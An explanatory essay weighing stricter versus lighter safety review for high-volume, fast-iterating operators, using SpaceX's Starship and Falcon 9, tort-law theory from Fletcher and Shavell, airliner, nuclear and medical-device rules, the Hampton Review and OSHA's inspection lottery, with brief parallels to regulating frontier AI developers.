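# Stricter Safety Review for High-Volume, Fast-Iterating Operators: The Case For and Against

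## What is in dispute: harm to others, volume, track record and prior review

Many governments require a company to satisfy a safety regulator before it launches a rocket, sells a new airliner or puts a medical implant on the market. Governments have long had to decide how strict this review should be, and the decision is harder for a high-volume operator, meaning a firm that carries out a risky activity, or sells a risky product, far more often than its peers. Some of these firms also iterate rapidly, releasing or testing many versions quickly and learning from the ones that fail. Such a firm can endanger more bystanders than its competitors because it does more, but it may also have the best safety record in its field, so regulators must decide whether to watch it more closely or less. Legislators now face much the same question about frontier developers, the companies that build the most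 capable general-purpose AI models.

SpaceX is an operator of this kind. On 16 January 2025 it launched the seventh test flight of Starship, a 400-foot rocket, from the Texas coast. The launch tower caught the returning booster, but about 90 seconds later the company lost contact with the upper stage, which caught fire and exploded. The wreckage fell towards airline routes over the Caribbean. ProPublica's *We’re Too Close to the Debris* (2026) uses agency documents, flight data and air traffic recordings to reconstruct what followed. At least 11 planes were inside the zone that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then closed, and they took up to 15 minutes to get out. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches and oversees air traffic, kept the zone shut for another 71 minutes. During the closure, an Iberia jet with 283 people aboard ran so low on fuel that its pilot declared an emergency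 and crossed the debris zone to land in San Juan. Debris landed on beaches and roads in Turks and Caicos and damaged a car, but injured nobody. Seven weeks later, while the investigation was still open, SpaceX launched another Starship with the FAA's permission, and it also exploded.

In the same year SpaceX launched its other rocket, the Falcon 9, 165 times. Every one of those flights delivered its payload, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025*. The only failed landing, as Wall (2025), in *SpaceX shatters its rocket launch record yet again*, reported, was a booster that touched down on its ship and then tipped over after a fire. Starship itself improved. SpaceX lost at least one of its two stages in each of the first three tests of 2025 and neither in the last two, and by November 2026, as Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends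 With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) recorded, the tower had caught the upper stage as well. (On that same flight SpaceX had called off the booster's catch for safety reasons and sent it to splash down offshore, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*.)

After the January explosion, the Air Line Pilots Association, a union of more than 80,000 pilots, urged the FAA to suspend Starship testing until someone had found and corrected the cause. The FAA told ProPublica that it makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable" by limiting the number of aircraft exposed. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the agency's commercial space office at the time, said the risk had stayed within regulatory limits. The two sides disagree about the odds, but even if they agreed on those, they would still disagree about who bore the risk and who should have had to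 approve it.

### Bystanders, permission and payment

In *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020) classify a flight's crew as first parties, its passengers as second parties, and people exposed for reasons unrelated to the flight, such as those who live near an airport, as third parties. Third-party risk is the chance of harm to people who neither take part in an activity nor agreed to its dangers. Passengers are second parties when two airliners collide, but if a drone hits an airliner, everyone aboard the airliner is a third party to the drone's flight. The Iberia passengers were likewise third parties to Starship's flight, because they had accepted the small risk of flying to the Caribbean but nobody had asked them about the rocket.

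The distinction matters because participants can protect themselves in ways bystanders can't. A test pilot can refuse to fly or ask for more money, and a passenger can choose another airline. Some people fall between the two groups, and US launch regulations set a separate limit for one such group, the staff of neighbouring operations. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR), a launch may expose any one of them to at most a one-in-100,000 chance of death or serious injury, compared with one in a million for a member of the public.

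Society has two main tools for controlling risks to third parties. Prior review requires a firm to pass a check by a regulator, or someone acting for it, before an activity goes ahead. Liability requires the firm to pay for harm after it has happened. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell describes the difference as one of timing. An inspector checks whether a restaurant meets the fire code even if it has never had a fire, while a court considers whether the owner was negligent only after one.

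Regulation and liability each have a weakness, which Shavell (1983) sets out formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The regulator knows less than the firm about the firm's risks, so it tends to set one standard for everybody, too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability leaves the decision to the better-informed firm, but gives it the full incentive to take care only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay. If *h* is the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that a victim sues, a self-interested firm takes care as if the harm were *q* × min(*h*, *y*). For example, if an accident would do $1 billion of damage, the firm owns $100 million and the chance of a suit is one half, the firm will act as if it were risking $50 million, a twentieth of the true figure. The model favours using both tools unless the incentive from liability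 is so weak that regulation alone does as well, or is undiminished, in which case liability is enough.

### Harm per event and harm per year

Most of this debate rests on comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. In Shavell's example, a restaurant has a 4% long-term risk of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm, so its expected harm is $4,000. Sprinklers would cut the risk to 1% and the expected harm to $1,000. The restaurant should install them because they cost $2,000 and prevent $3,000 of expected harm.

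For an activity that a firm repeats, there is one more factor:

yearly expected harm = chance of an accident per event × harm per accident × number of events

When the harm is to people, multiplying the first two factors gives the event's expected casualties (Ec), the average number of deaths and serious injuries that analysts predict for it.

| | Events per year | Ec per event | Ec per year |
|---|---|---|---|
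| Operator A | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Operator B | 400 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |

B is five times safer than A per event but acts 40 times as often, so its expected yearly harm is eight times A's. On average, B causes one casualty every 125 years and A causes one every 1,000 years. To match A's yearly total without cutting its volume, B would have to reduce its risk to 0.0000025 expected casualties per event, one-fortieth of A's.

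Which comparison is fair depends partly on what would happen without B. If A and firms like it would otherwise carry out the same 400 events, the yearly total would be 0.04, and B has cut it by four fifths. If B's low costs have led to events that nobody else would have staged, B has added the harm from those events. Real cases are probably a mix of the two. Of the 165 Falcon 9 flights in 2025, 123 carried satellites for SpaceX's own Starlink internet service, and other launch companies seem unlikely to have flown most of those.

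The choice affects how a regulator writes the limit. A per-event limit caps the risk of each launch, flight or release. American launch rules cap this risk at 0.0001 expected casualties for the general public, with a separate limit for people in aircraft, and both A and B would pass. A cumulative limit caps the total risk from all events in a period, usually a year. A cumulative limit of 0.005 would not affect A, but B would have to stop after its 250th event. Jiang and colleagues calculate yearly risk this way, by adding up the expected third-party deaths from every flight. When they examined European and American drone rules in 2020, they found none that assessed the cumulative risk from many flights a year over the same area.

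The formula also gives only an average, which can hide very different accidents. B's 0.00002 could be a one-in-50,000 chance of hurting one person, or a one-in-50-million chance of hurting a thousand. Jiang and colleagues explain that some countries address this for hazardous installations by requiring the chance of an accident that kills *n* or more people to stay below *C*/*n*^α, where *C* is a constant. With α = 1, the value they give for Britain, accidents that kill 100 or more must be 100 times rarer than accidents that kill at least one. With α = 2, the Dutch value, they must be 10,000 times rarer. The Dutch limit reflects a judgment that one disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, and arithmetic can't settle whether that judgment is right.

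### What "stricter" can mean, and what can trigger it

Stricter review of operator B could mean a tougher standard, such as a cap of 0.00001 per event where A has 0.0001. It could also mean more checking against the same standard, with an inspector looking at every design change instead of every tenth, or more independent evidence, so that the people who built the product are not the ones who vouch for it. Regulators differ a good deal on how much independence they require. American launch rules require a test team independent of the developers to check safety-critical software, though the wording allows that team to work for the same company. Under delegated approval, a regulator lets a firm's own employees certify that its products meet the rules.

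These demands differ in practice. A long clean record is a sensible reason to inspect B less often, but a much weaker reason to let B impose more risk on the people underneath, because B's care last year does not protect them from a looser limit this year. A tougher standard does little good if the only evidence that B meets it is B's own calculation.

A regulator could base stricter review on possible severity (how bad the worst plausible accident would be), volume, or track record (the operator's past accidents, violations and successes, used to predict its future safety). The American launch rules use severity and track record. An operator must calculate how many casualties to expect if a given failure occurred, however unlikely that failure is. If the result exceeds 0.01, the operator needs a more reliable system for aborting the flight. Estimates of a rocket's chance of failure must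 take account of its past flights. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator must use the results of other vehicles that companies developed and launched in similar circumstances. The casualty limits apply to each launch separately, regardless of how many launches the operator conducts.

### Rapid iteration and the evidence it produces

An operator's volume affects its track record, because each additional operation gives more evidence of how it performs. A firm that flies every few weeks also finds a defect sooner than one that flies once a year, and can test the repair almost at once. After a Starship booster failed on its return in May 2026, the FAA had closed its review by mid-July and cleared the next flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). But each repair also changes the product slightly, so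 the earlier successes are evidence about a slightly different version.

In 2018, NASA had to decide whether flights of an upgraded rocket would count toward its safety record. It wanted seven successful flights of the Falcon 9 before it would put astronauts aboard. SpaceX then introduced a version with more than 100 upgrades, and Klotz reported in *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn’t Count For Commercial Crew Certification* that NASA would not count its debut. The seven flights had to be in "crew configuration", according to Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly*, and SpaceX was still working on a safer helium tank that crewed launches needed. The upgrades were meant to make the rocket safer and quite possibly did, but after years of flying, the Falcon 9 still had no flights that counted toward the seven.

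Software changes faster still. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a reliability assessment of an AI service holds only for the configuration assessed, including the model's weights (its learned numbers), standing instructions, filters and request routing. Old evidence may still be useful after one of these changes. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the failure history of older machines to judge new ones, though software makes this harder.

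Restarting the count of trials after each change can be less cautious than keeping the full record. If software fails during a reliability test, an assessor might fix the fault and begin a new run of trials. This looks strict, but it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more conservative to keep both in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

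So the size of a record depends on whether one counts all of an operator's events or only those of a single version. If operator B changes its design after every ten events, its 400 events a year are spread over 40 versions. B then has no more direct evidence about any one version than A collects in a year, and how much the other 390 events should count is debatable.

### Three views

People who think review should depend on possible harm would review B more strictly than A, however good B's record, because of its yearly total, which is eight times A's, or the worst accident it could cause. People who think review should depend on past record would review A more strictly, because B's record is five times better per event. Others would let both firms go ahead without asking permission, learn from failures, and pay in full for the damage.

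## The case for scaling review to the harm others could suffer

People who would review operator B more strictly than operator A usually start with the people under B's flights, who gain little from them, can't stop them, and put B in no danger in return. George Fletcher, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, based a theory of accident law on this imbalance.

### Risks that run one way

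Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they imposed on the injurer. He called such risks nonreciprocal. A pilot endangers the families in the houses below, who do not endanger the plane, so if it crashes on them the pilot or the owner must pay, even if the pilot was careful. Two pilots flying near each other pose the same collision risk to each other, so neither owes the other compensation unless one was negligent.

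Fletcher applied the idea to old cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s involving a different Fletcher, water from a landowner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made the landowner pay. Fletcher thought the case would have gone the other way in a district full of mills and reservoirs, where every owner put the others at risk of flooding. In a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm. The court accepted that this was reasonable but still awarded the dock's owner $500 for the damage.

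The Minnesota case matters most for high-volume operators, who usually defend themselves by citing the value of what they do. That defence succeeds under the rival approach, which Fletcher called the paradigm of reasonableness, because victims bear their own losses if the activity does more good than harm. Under Fletcher's own principle, the benefit to everyone else does not affect what the operator owes the person it hurt. He modelled the principle on John Rawls's first principle of justice, so that each person has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later described his principle as Kantian and its rival as utilitarian.

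B's good record helps its case only a little under this theory. It shows that each flight is fairly safe, but the people below still bear a risk that they don't impose on B in return, and 400 flights a year may expose them to more danger than A's neighbours face. Fletcher did accept that everybody must put up with background risks, such as the ones neighbours impose on each other by keeping pets. If B's yearly risk fell to that level, his argument would probably no longer apply to it.

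Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to make liability depend on whether one party exposes another to a risk without facing a similar risk in return. He thinks two other considerations override this one: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. This changes little for falling rocket debris, since a passenger already in the air cannot avoid it and SpaceX gets much of the benefit. It would change more for a widely used product, because many of the people at risk also use it.

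The more serious difficulty is that Fletcher's principle does not justify prior review. He wrote that compensation stands in for the victim's right to equal security, and that the victim has no right to stop the activity, because society may often need to distribute risk unequally. Taken alone, his argument supports letting operators iterate and pay for the damage. To justify requiring permission first, one must also show that compensation will sometimes fail.

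### Abnormally dangerous activities

American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, already applies a stricter rule to some dangerous activities. In most accident cases, the injurer pays only if it was negligent, meaning that it took less than reasonable care. For abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example, the injurer is strictly liable and pays however careful it was. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute writes for judges, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

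A firm can't escape the danger condition by showing that it is careful, because the test assumes reasonable care. This condition fits the severity view. The common-use condition works against that view by excluding common activities from strict liability, and Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues for dropping it. An activity is common if a large fraction of the community does it, like driving, but also if a single company does it everywhere, like supplying gas or electricity. American courts have classed operating a dam, storing petroleum products and transporting hazardous substances as common. Shavell could find no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and he traced the condition to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938.

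In his main argument, Shavell supposes that one person in a town does something dangerous to the neighbours and would act more safely under strict liability. If hundreds of people in the town do the same thing, each is as dangerous as before and would respond the same way, yet the law exempts them all. He adds that the reverse rule, which would exempt only rare activities, would do less damage. Motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015, and exempting the few people who keep poisonous snakes would do far less harm than exempting drivers.

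A high-volume operator can therefore move from strict liability to the milder negligence rule by growing, without becoming safer. Something like this has happened to airlines. In 1972 Fletcher cited the latest version of the Restatement for the rule that aircraft owners are strictly liable for damage on the ground. In 2018 Shavell listed airlines among the activities that courts could consider common, and reported that negligence is the norm in suits over ground damage.

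Shavell and Fletcher agree that firms such as railways and pipeline operators should be strictly liable, but their reasons differ and lead to different conclusions when people impose risks on each other. Shavell imagines a community of farmers who burn off their fields and sometimes set fire to each other's. Each loses $500 a year to stray fires, which they could prevent if each spent $100 a year on a precaution. Under the negligence rule nobody takes the precaution, because a court could not tell who had skipped it. Strict liability would lead them all to take it, leaving each farmer $400 a year better off. Under Fletcher's principle, the farmers would have no claim against each other because the risks are equal. Shavell counts this against the principle and instead judges rules by how much harm they prevent, as most safety regulators do.

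### Why taking care does not limit volume

The economic case for caring about volume comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which points out that a duty of care governs how people act on each occasion but not how often they act. Drivers who always take due care are never liable, so liability gives them no reason to consider pedestrians when deciding how many miles to drive. Some will drive on a whim, though each trip adds a little to the number of accidents.

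For a business, liability rules affect the amount of activity through prices. Under a negligence rule, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so competition keeps those costs out of the fare. Rides are then too cheap, people take too many of them, and taxis hit more pedestrians. Under strict liability, the fare rises by the expected cost of accidents, and demand falls. *Liability Rules in Principle* notes that, similarly, a manufacturer whose defect rate is low enough to count as non-negligent has no incentive to consider the remaining injuries when it decides how many units to make.

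Suppose, using invented figures, that operator B has taken every reasonable precaution and each flight still carries $80,000 of expected harm to strangers. The 300th flight of the year would earn B $200,000, and the 400th would earn $50,000. Under the negligence rule, B makes both flights, and the 400th leaves society $30,000 worse off. Under strict liability, B expects to pay $80,000 for each flight, so it makes the 300th and cancels the 400th.

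A per-event limit has the same gap as the negligence rule because it controls how carefully the operator launches but lets the operator decide how many times to launch.

A common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage activities that benefit everybody. Shavell answers with the example of a blasting firm that does $5,000 of harm to strangers on each job and brings them $1,000 of benefit. Ideally, the firm would pay $4,000. Under the negligence rule it pays nothing, so it does too much blasting, and under strict liability it pays $5,000, so it does too little. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy brings its net payment to the ideal $4,000. The same could apply to a satellite company that says its launches bring internet access to remote villages. If the benefit is real, a government can pay for it openly, which seems better than letting the company leave some of its accident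 costs with strangers. Without the subsidy, which rule comes closer to the ideal depends on the size of the harm and the benefit.

If strict liability worked, it would address both how carefully B flies and how often, without an inspector. B would decide for itself which flights were worth the risk.

### When payment afterwards is not enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability and regulation on the three factors in his formal model (knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit) and on administrative cost. He concludes that societies have broadly chosen well between them, with heavy regulation concentrated on serious hazards to health and the environment.

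Two of these count against strict prior review of a firm like B. Its engineers know the machine far better than an inspector does, and the gap widens with every new version. Review also costs more as volume grows, since 400 reviews a year cost money even if nothing goes wrong, while courts act only after someone is hurt.

Lawsuits are less likely when the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace, which strengthens the case for prior review. An airline passenger delayed for an hour by a debris closure is unlikely to sue, and people who fall ill years after a chemical leak may never learn the cause. But the strongest of the four arguments for prior review is that an operator may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, because this argument gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

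Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an activity with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that would remove the risk entirely costs $30 million. This is far less than the expected harm to society, but the firm won't pay $30 million to save itself $10 million. It would buy the precaution only if its assets exceeded $3 billion.

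Now suppose that the firm has an excellent record, and that on the strength of it everyone agrees that the true chance is 0.4%.

| | Chance of accident 1% | Chance of accident 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to others | $100 million | $40 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $10 million | $4 million |
| Gain to society from the $30 million precaution | $70 million | $10 million |
| Gain to the firm from the same precaution | –$20 million | –$26 million |

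The good record makes the accident less likely, but the firm would still bear only a tenth of the harm, because that fraction depends on its assets and the size of the accident, not its likelihood. This is the best reason to scale review to severity. A record can show that a firm has been careful so far, but it doesn't give the firm enough money to pay for a disaster, so the firm has the same weak financial reason to stay careful.

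*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) finds that firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause take too little care and enter activities they ought to avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company might not have built the plant if it had expected to pay for any losses in full.

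The negligence rule does somewhat better than strict liability because a firm that takes due care escapes liability. Suppose the $30 million precaution only halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. It is still worth buying because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the firm's expected loss by 0.5% of its assets, so only a firm with more than $6 billion would buy it. Under negligence, it reduces the expected loss by the whole 1%, so a firm with more than $3 billion would buy it. Our firm, with $1 billion, would not buy it under either rule.

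Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself. Full cover for the $10 billion accident would cost about $100 million at a fair price, and $90 million of that would pay for losses the firm could never have borne. Shavell shows that firms in this position will sensibly buy too little insurance or none. Governments can require insurance or bar firms below a minimum size. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both rules. Either may shut out small firms whose activity is worth having. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and less careful if it can't. An insurer would probably struggle to see the precautions behind a product that changes every few weeks.

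A government could also charge the firm in advance for the harm it is expected to cause. If a company with $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, it could afford the expected $100 million a year, though it could not pay the $10 billion afterwards. But someone would first have to estimate the probability and size of the harm, which is most of what a safety regulator does.

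The argument supports more review for firms whose worst possible accident is large compared with their assets, and these need not be the market leaders. A start-up with $20 million that flies the same rocket as an industry giant has much less to lose, so on this reasoning it needs closer review. The argument applies to the giant only if its accidents could cause more damage than it could pay for, or harm that money can't repair. Death is the obvious example of such harm, and there the argument from assets and Fletcher's argument from equal security lead to the same conclusion.

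Prior review can also benefit the firms that go through it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits deters firms from worthwhile activities. If a regulator sets a safety standard beforehand, and meeting it protects firms from some or all lawsuits, more of them may go ahead.

### Airliners, reactors and implants

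Three American regulators already scale their demands to the severity of potential harm. Each lets a firm's good reputation affect how much checking it gets or what evidence it must produce, but holds every firm to the same safety standard.

The FAA's rules for large airliners classify each failure of an aircraft's systems by its effect on the plane and the people aboard, and require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

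| Failure | What it would do | Must be rarer than, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, perhaps with some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduce safety margins, or seriously injure or kill a few of those aboard | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

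An airliner's design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. FAA guidance explains how the agency arrived at the limit of one in a billion. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. The agency wanted new designs to do no worse, so it allowed one accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures together. It then assumed, arbitrarily by its own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

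The amount of checking also depends on how severe a failure would be. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software that the FAA accepts, sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would have only minor effects and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For 30 of those 71, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

A manufacturer with an excellent safety record has to meet the same limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure as a newcomer. Years of trouble-free service by similar equipment can support the safety case for a simple system, and an established firm may also be allowed to certify more of its own work under delegated approval. Because the limit applies per flight hour, it would not become stricter if the manufacturer sold twice as many aircraft. If an airliner's fleet flew ten million hours a year, and each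 of the 100 catastrophic failures occurred exactly at its limit, the fleet would lose one aircraft a year on average, though real airliners do much better than that.

Emergency planning for nuclear plants scales with the area an accident could affect. Around a typical American plant, state and local authorities must be ready to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles, and to protect food and water supplies within about 50. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed operators of small reactors and other new designs to base the inner zone instead on where people might receive more than 10 millisieverts of radiation in the 96 hours after a release, taking into account how likely the accidents are. The average American receives 10 millisieverts from all sources in about a year and a half. If the zone fits inside the site boundary, the operator needs no emergency zone outside it.

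A small reactor can have a much smaller zone than a large one because it holds less radioactive material to release. A utility that has run a large plant for forty years without an incident gets no such reduction. Its record does affect how much attention inspectors give it, but the commission handles that separately.

Medical devices are a less pure example, because patients agree to their treatment and so are second parties. But few patients can judge how safe an implant is. According to Shavell's 1980 paper, if customers know only how dangerous a type of product is on average, a maker can't charge more for a safer version, so every maker has a reason to skimp on safety.

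US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages, whose makers must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), follow manufacturing rules and report problems, but mostly don't need permission to sell them. Class II covers devices such as powered wheelchairs, which must also meet requirements specific to their type. Their makers usually have to show the FDA that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as replacement heart valves. Their makers must normally supply scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, to give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

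A device's class depends on its type and use, not its maker, so a company with fifty approved implants goes through the same process with its fifty-first. The FDA may move a whole type of device to a lower class as evidence builds up. But a device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III by default, however harmless it looks, until the agency decides otherwise.

### Applying the view to SpaceX

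In late 2020, SpaceX asked the FAA for a waiver to exceed the maximum public risk when flying a Starship prototype. The agency refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former acting chief of staff of the FAA's commercial space office, criticized the company in SpaceNews a few months later. He praised its achievements and called explosions part of the learning curve, but argued that a leader in private spaceflight had to set a better example. He held that the limit on public risk applied to the most successful company in the business as it did to everybody else, and he did not ask for tougher rules. In his experience, the agency had never refused a launch licence and had demanded changes only when a proposal endangered public safety or national security.

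New Space Economy went further in an April 2026 article, arguing that frequent launches impose a cumulative burden that per-launch licensing does not account for. Pilots fly around closed airspace, residents face road and beach closures, and debris reaches foreign coasts. The article proposed one framework for companies that fly a mature rocket often and a tougher one for a company "testing a massive new system with repeated public failures". The choice of framework would depend partly on the vehicle's track record, not the company's, so Starship would get the tougher one however well the Falcon 9 had flown.

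In August 2025, according to the same article, the California Coastal Commission voted against a proposal to raise Falcon 9 launches from Vandenberg Space Force Base from 50 a year to 95. Its concerns included the pace of expansion and the public's use of the coast. Hardly anyone could have complained about the rocket's reliability, but that reliability doesn't help people who have to leave a beach at every launch, and the 95th closure disrupts them as much as the first.

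### Who estimates the worst case

The weakest part of scaling review by severity is that somebody has to judge how severe an accident could be, and often that is the firm itself. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that the crew would recognise the problem and promptly correct it. Under the airliner scale, that label allowed a failure rate ten thousand times higher than "catastrophic" would have. It also exempted MCAS, which took its reading from one sensor, from the ban on single points of failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

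Regulators' own estimates can be inconsistent too. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, while it continued to require evacuation plans for 10 miles around plants in the United States. The commission could point to differences between the two situations, including how little it knew about the state of the Japanese reactors, but critics of the American zones have cited the 50-mile advice ever since.

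Overestimates cause a different problem, because a sufficiently terrible scenario can justify any burden. Suppose somebody describes how a new product could kill all eight billion people on Earth. At a chance of one in a million, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and almost no precaution would be too expensive. At one in a trillion it is 0.008, still 80 times the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties that American rules set for a rocket launch. To meet that limit, the maker would have to show that the chance was below about one in 80 trillion. No test could show that, and a safety record of any realistic length would be compatible with all these figures, so the regulator would be setting the burden by how frightening the scenario was.

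In practice, regulators avoid this by capping severity or by requiring a scenario to be justified before it counts. The airliner scale stops at "catastrophic", so a jet with 50 seats and one with 500 must meet the same one-in-a-billion standard, even though ten times as many people could die in the larger jet. The 2023 nuclear rule counts an accident only after considering how likely it is. For medical devices, the FDA sets the class of a whole type through a public process, so a company's rivals or critics can't raise its burden by inventing a new danger for one product. Each method gives firms a burden they can predict but gives up some of the protection that the severity view promises.

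These methods work best where engineers understand how the harm would happen. They can calculate how far debris travels from an exploding rocket or how much radiation reaches a town, and argue about the inputs. For harms nobody has yet seen, such as the worst that people fear from AI, experts disagree about whether the accident is possible at all. Legislators have tended to rely instead on things they can measure, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Regulators have to decide whose estimate to believe before they can use severity to set how strictly to review such a product.

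## The case for lighter review of operators with a good record

A regulator can count a firm's past accidents and violations even when it can't settle how bad an accident might be. Supporters of lighter review for operators with a good record think those counts are the better guide. Inspectors are scarce, and checking firms that follow the rules leaves less time for those that break them. On this view, most firms follow the rules, so most routine checks take up both sides' time and find little. Fewer visits for firms with clean records would also give them another reason to keep those records clean.

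The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has too few inspectors to visit every workplace, so it has to choose which ones to inspect. OSHA and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

### The Hampton Review and earned recognition

Britain made this argument official policy. In 2004 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked Philip Hampton how regulators could cut the cost of inspection without weakening protection. Hampton's report, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together made more than three million inspections a year, and found that many went to the wrong places. The Environment Agency, for example, inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year. Trading standards officers,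 who check shops' scales among other things, visited only 60% of high-risk premises in 2002–03 but made twice as many visits to low-risk premises as to high-risk ones.

Hampton recommended that regulators should not inspect without a reason, and that the burden should fall least on the firms with the best compliance records. He called this "earned autonomy", and only 25 of the 63 national regulators practised it. He thought his proposals could cut inspections by up to a third, partly because the Environment Agency had already cut its visits to waste sites from 125,000 to 84,000 a year by scoring each site's risk.

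The government accepted all 35 of Hampton's recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*. A code for regulators followed. SHP Online's *Businesses and unions react to Regulators’ Compliance Code* quotes the responsible minister, Shriti Vadera, saying that it required them to "ease the burdens placed on those who operate within the rules". Officials later called this approach "earned recognition", and the UK government's *Earned Recognition Plan* reviewed every type of farm inspection to see where it could apply. Since 2018 the agency that inspects lorries has offered hauliers a lower chance of being stopped at the roadside if they regularly share data on maintenance and drivers' hours.

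Hampton considered only the cost of checking, not the standards firms should meet, so a firm with a good record would get fewer visits but no permission to pollute more. He wanted risk scores to include potential harm as well as past performance. The Environment Agency's score for industrial sites included the type of activity, its location and its permitted discharges, so a chemical works with a perfect record could still get more visits than a small site with a mediocre one. Hampton insisted on keeping some random inspections to test the scores and to remind every firm that an inspector might come.

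He also wanted tougher penalties. In one case, a man took £60,000 to dump toxic waste that would have cost £167,000 to incinerate, and the court fined him £30,000. A regulator that visits less often needs fines large enough to deter violations.

One of Hampton's examples supports his case less than he implied. In a year, officers checked 370,000 alcohol measures, of which 2% were wrong, and 18,600 traders' weights, of which 6% were wrong. He suggested doubling the checks on weights and cutting those on alcohol measures by about three quarters, which would save a quarter of a million inspections. But at the same error rates, officers would find about 3,900 errors a year instead of about 8,500. This did not trouble Hampton, because most alcohol measures are designed to fail in the customer's favour. He may well be right, but his argument rests on how little harm the errors do rather than on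 the traders' records.

### Sending inspectors where injuries are high

OSHA's inspections provide better evidence because for years the agency chose some of them by lottery. Every year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Counting only injuries that kept someone off work or off their normal duties, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 for private employers. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked at random which ones to inspect.

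Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this lottery as an experiment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They compared about 7,000 cases from the 2001–2010 lists in which the software assigned a workplace to inspection and about 9,000 in which it did not. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They value the prevented injuries at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

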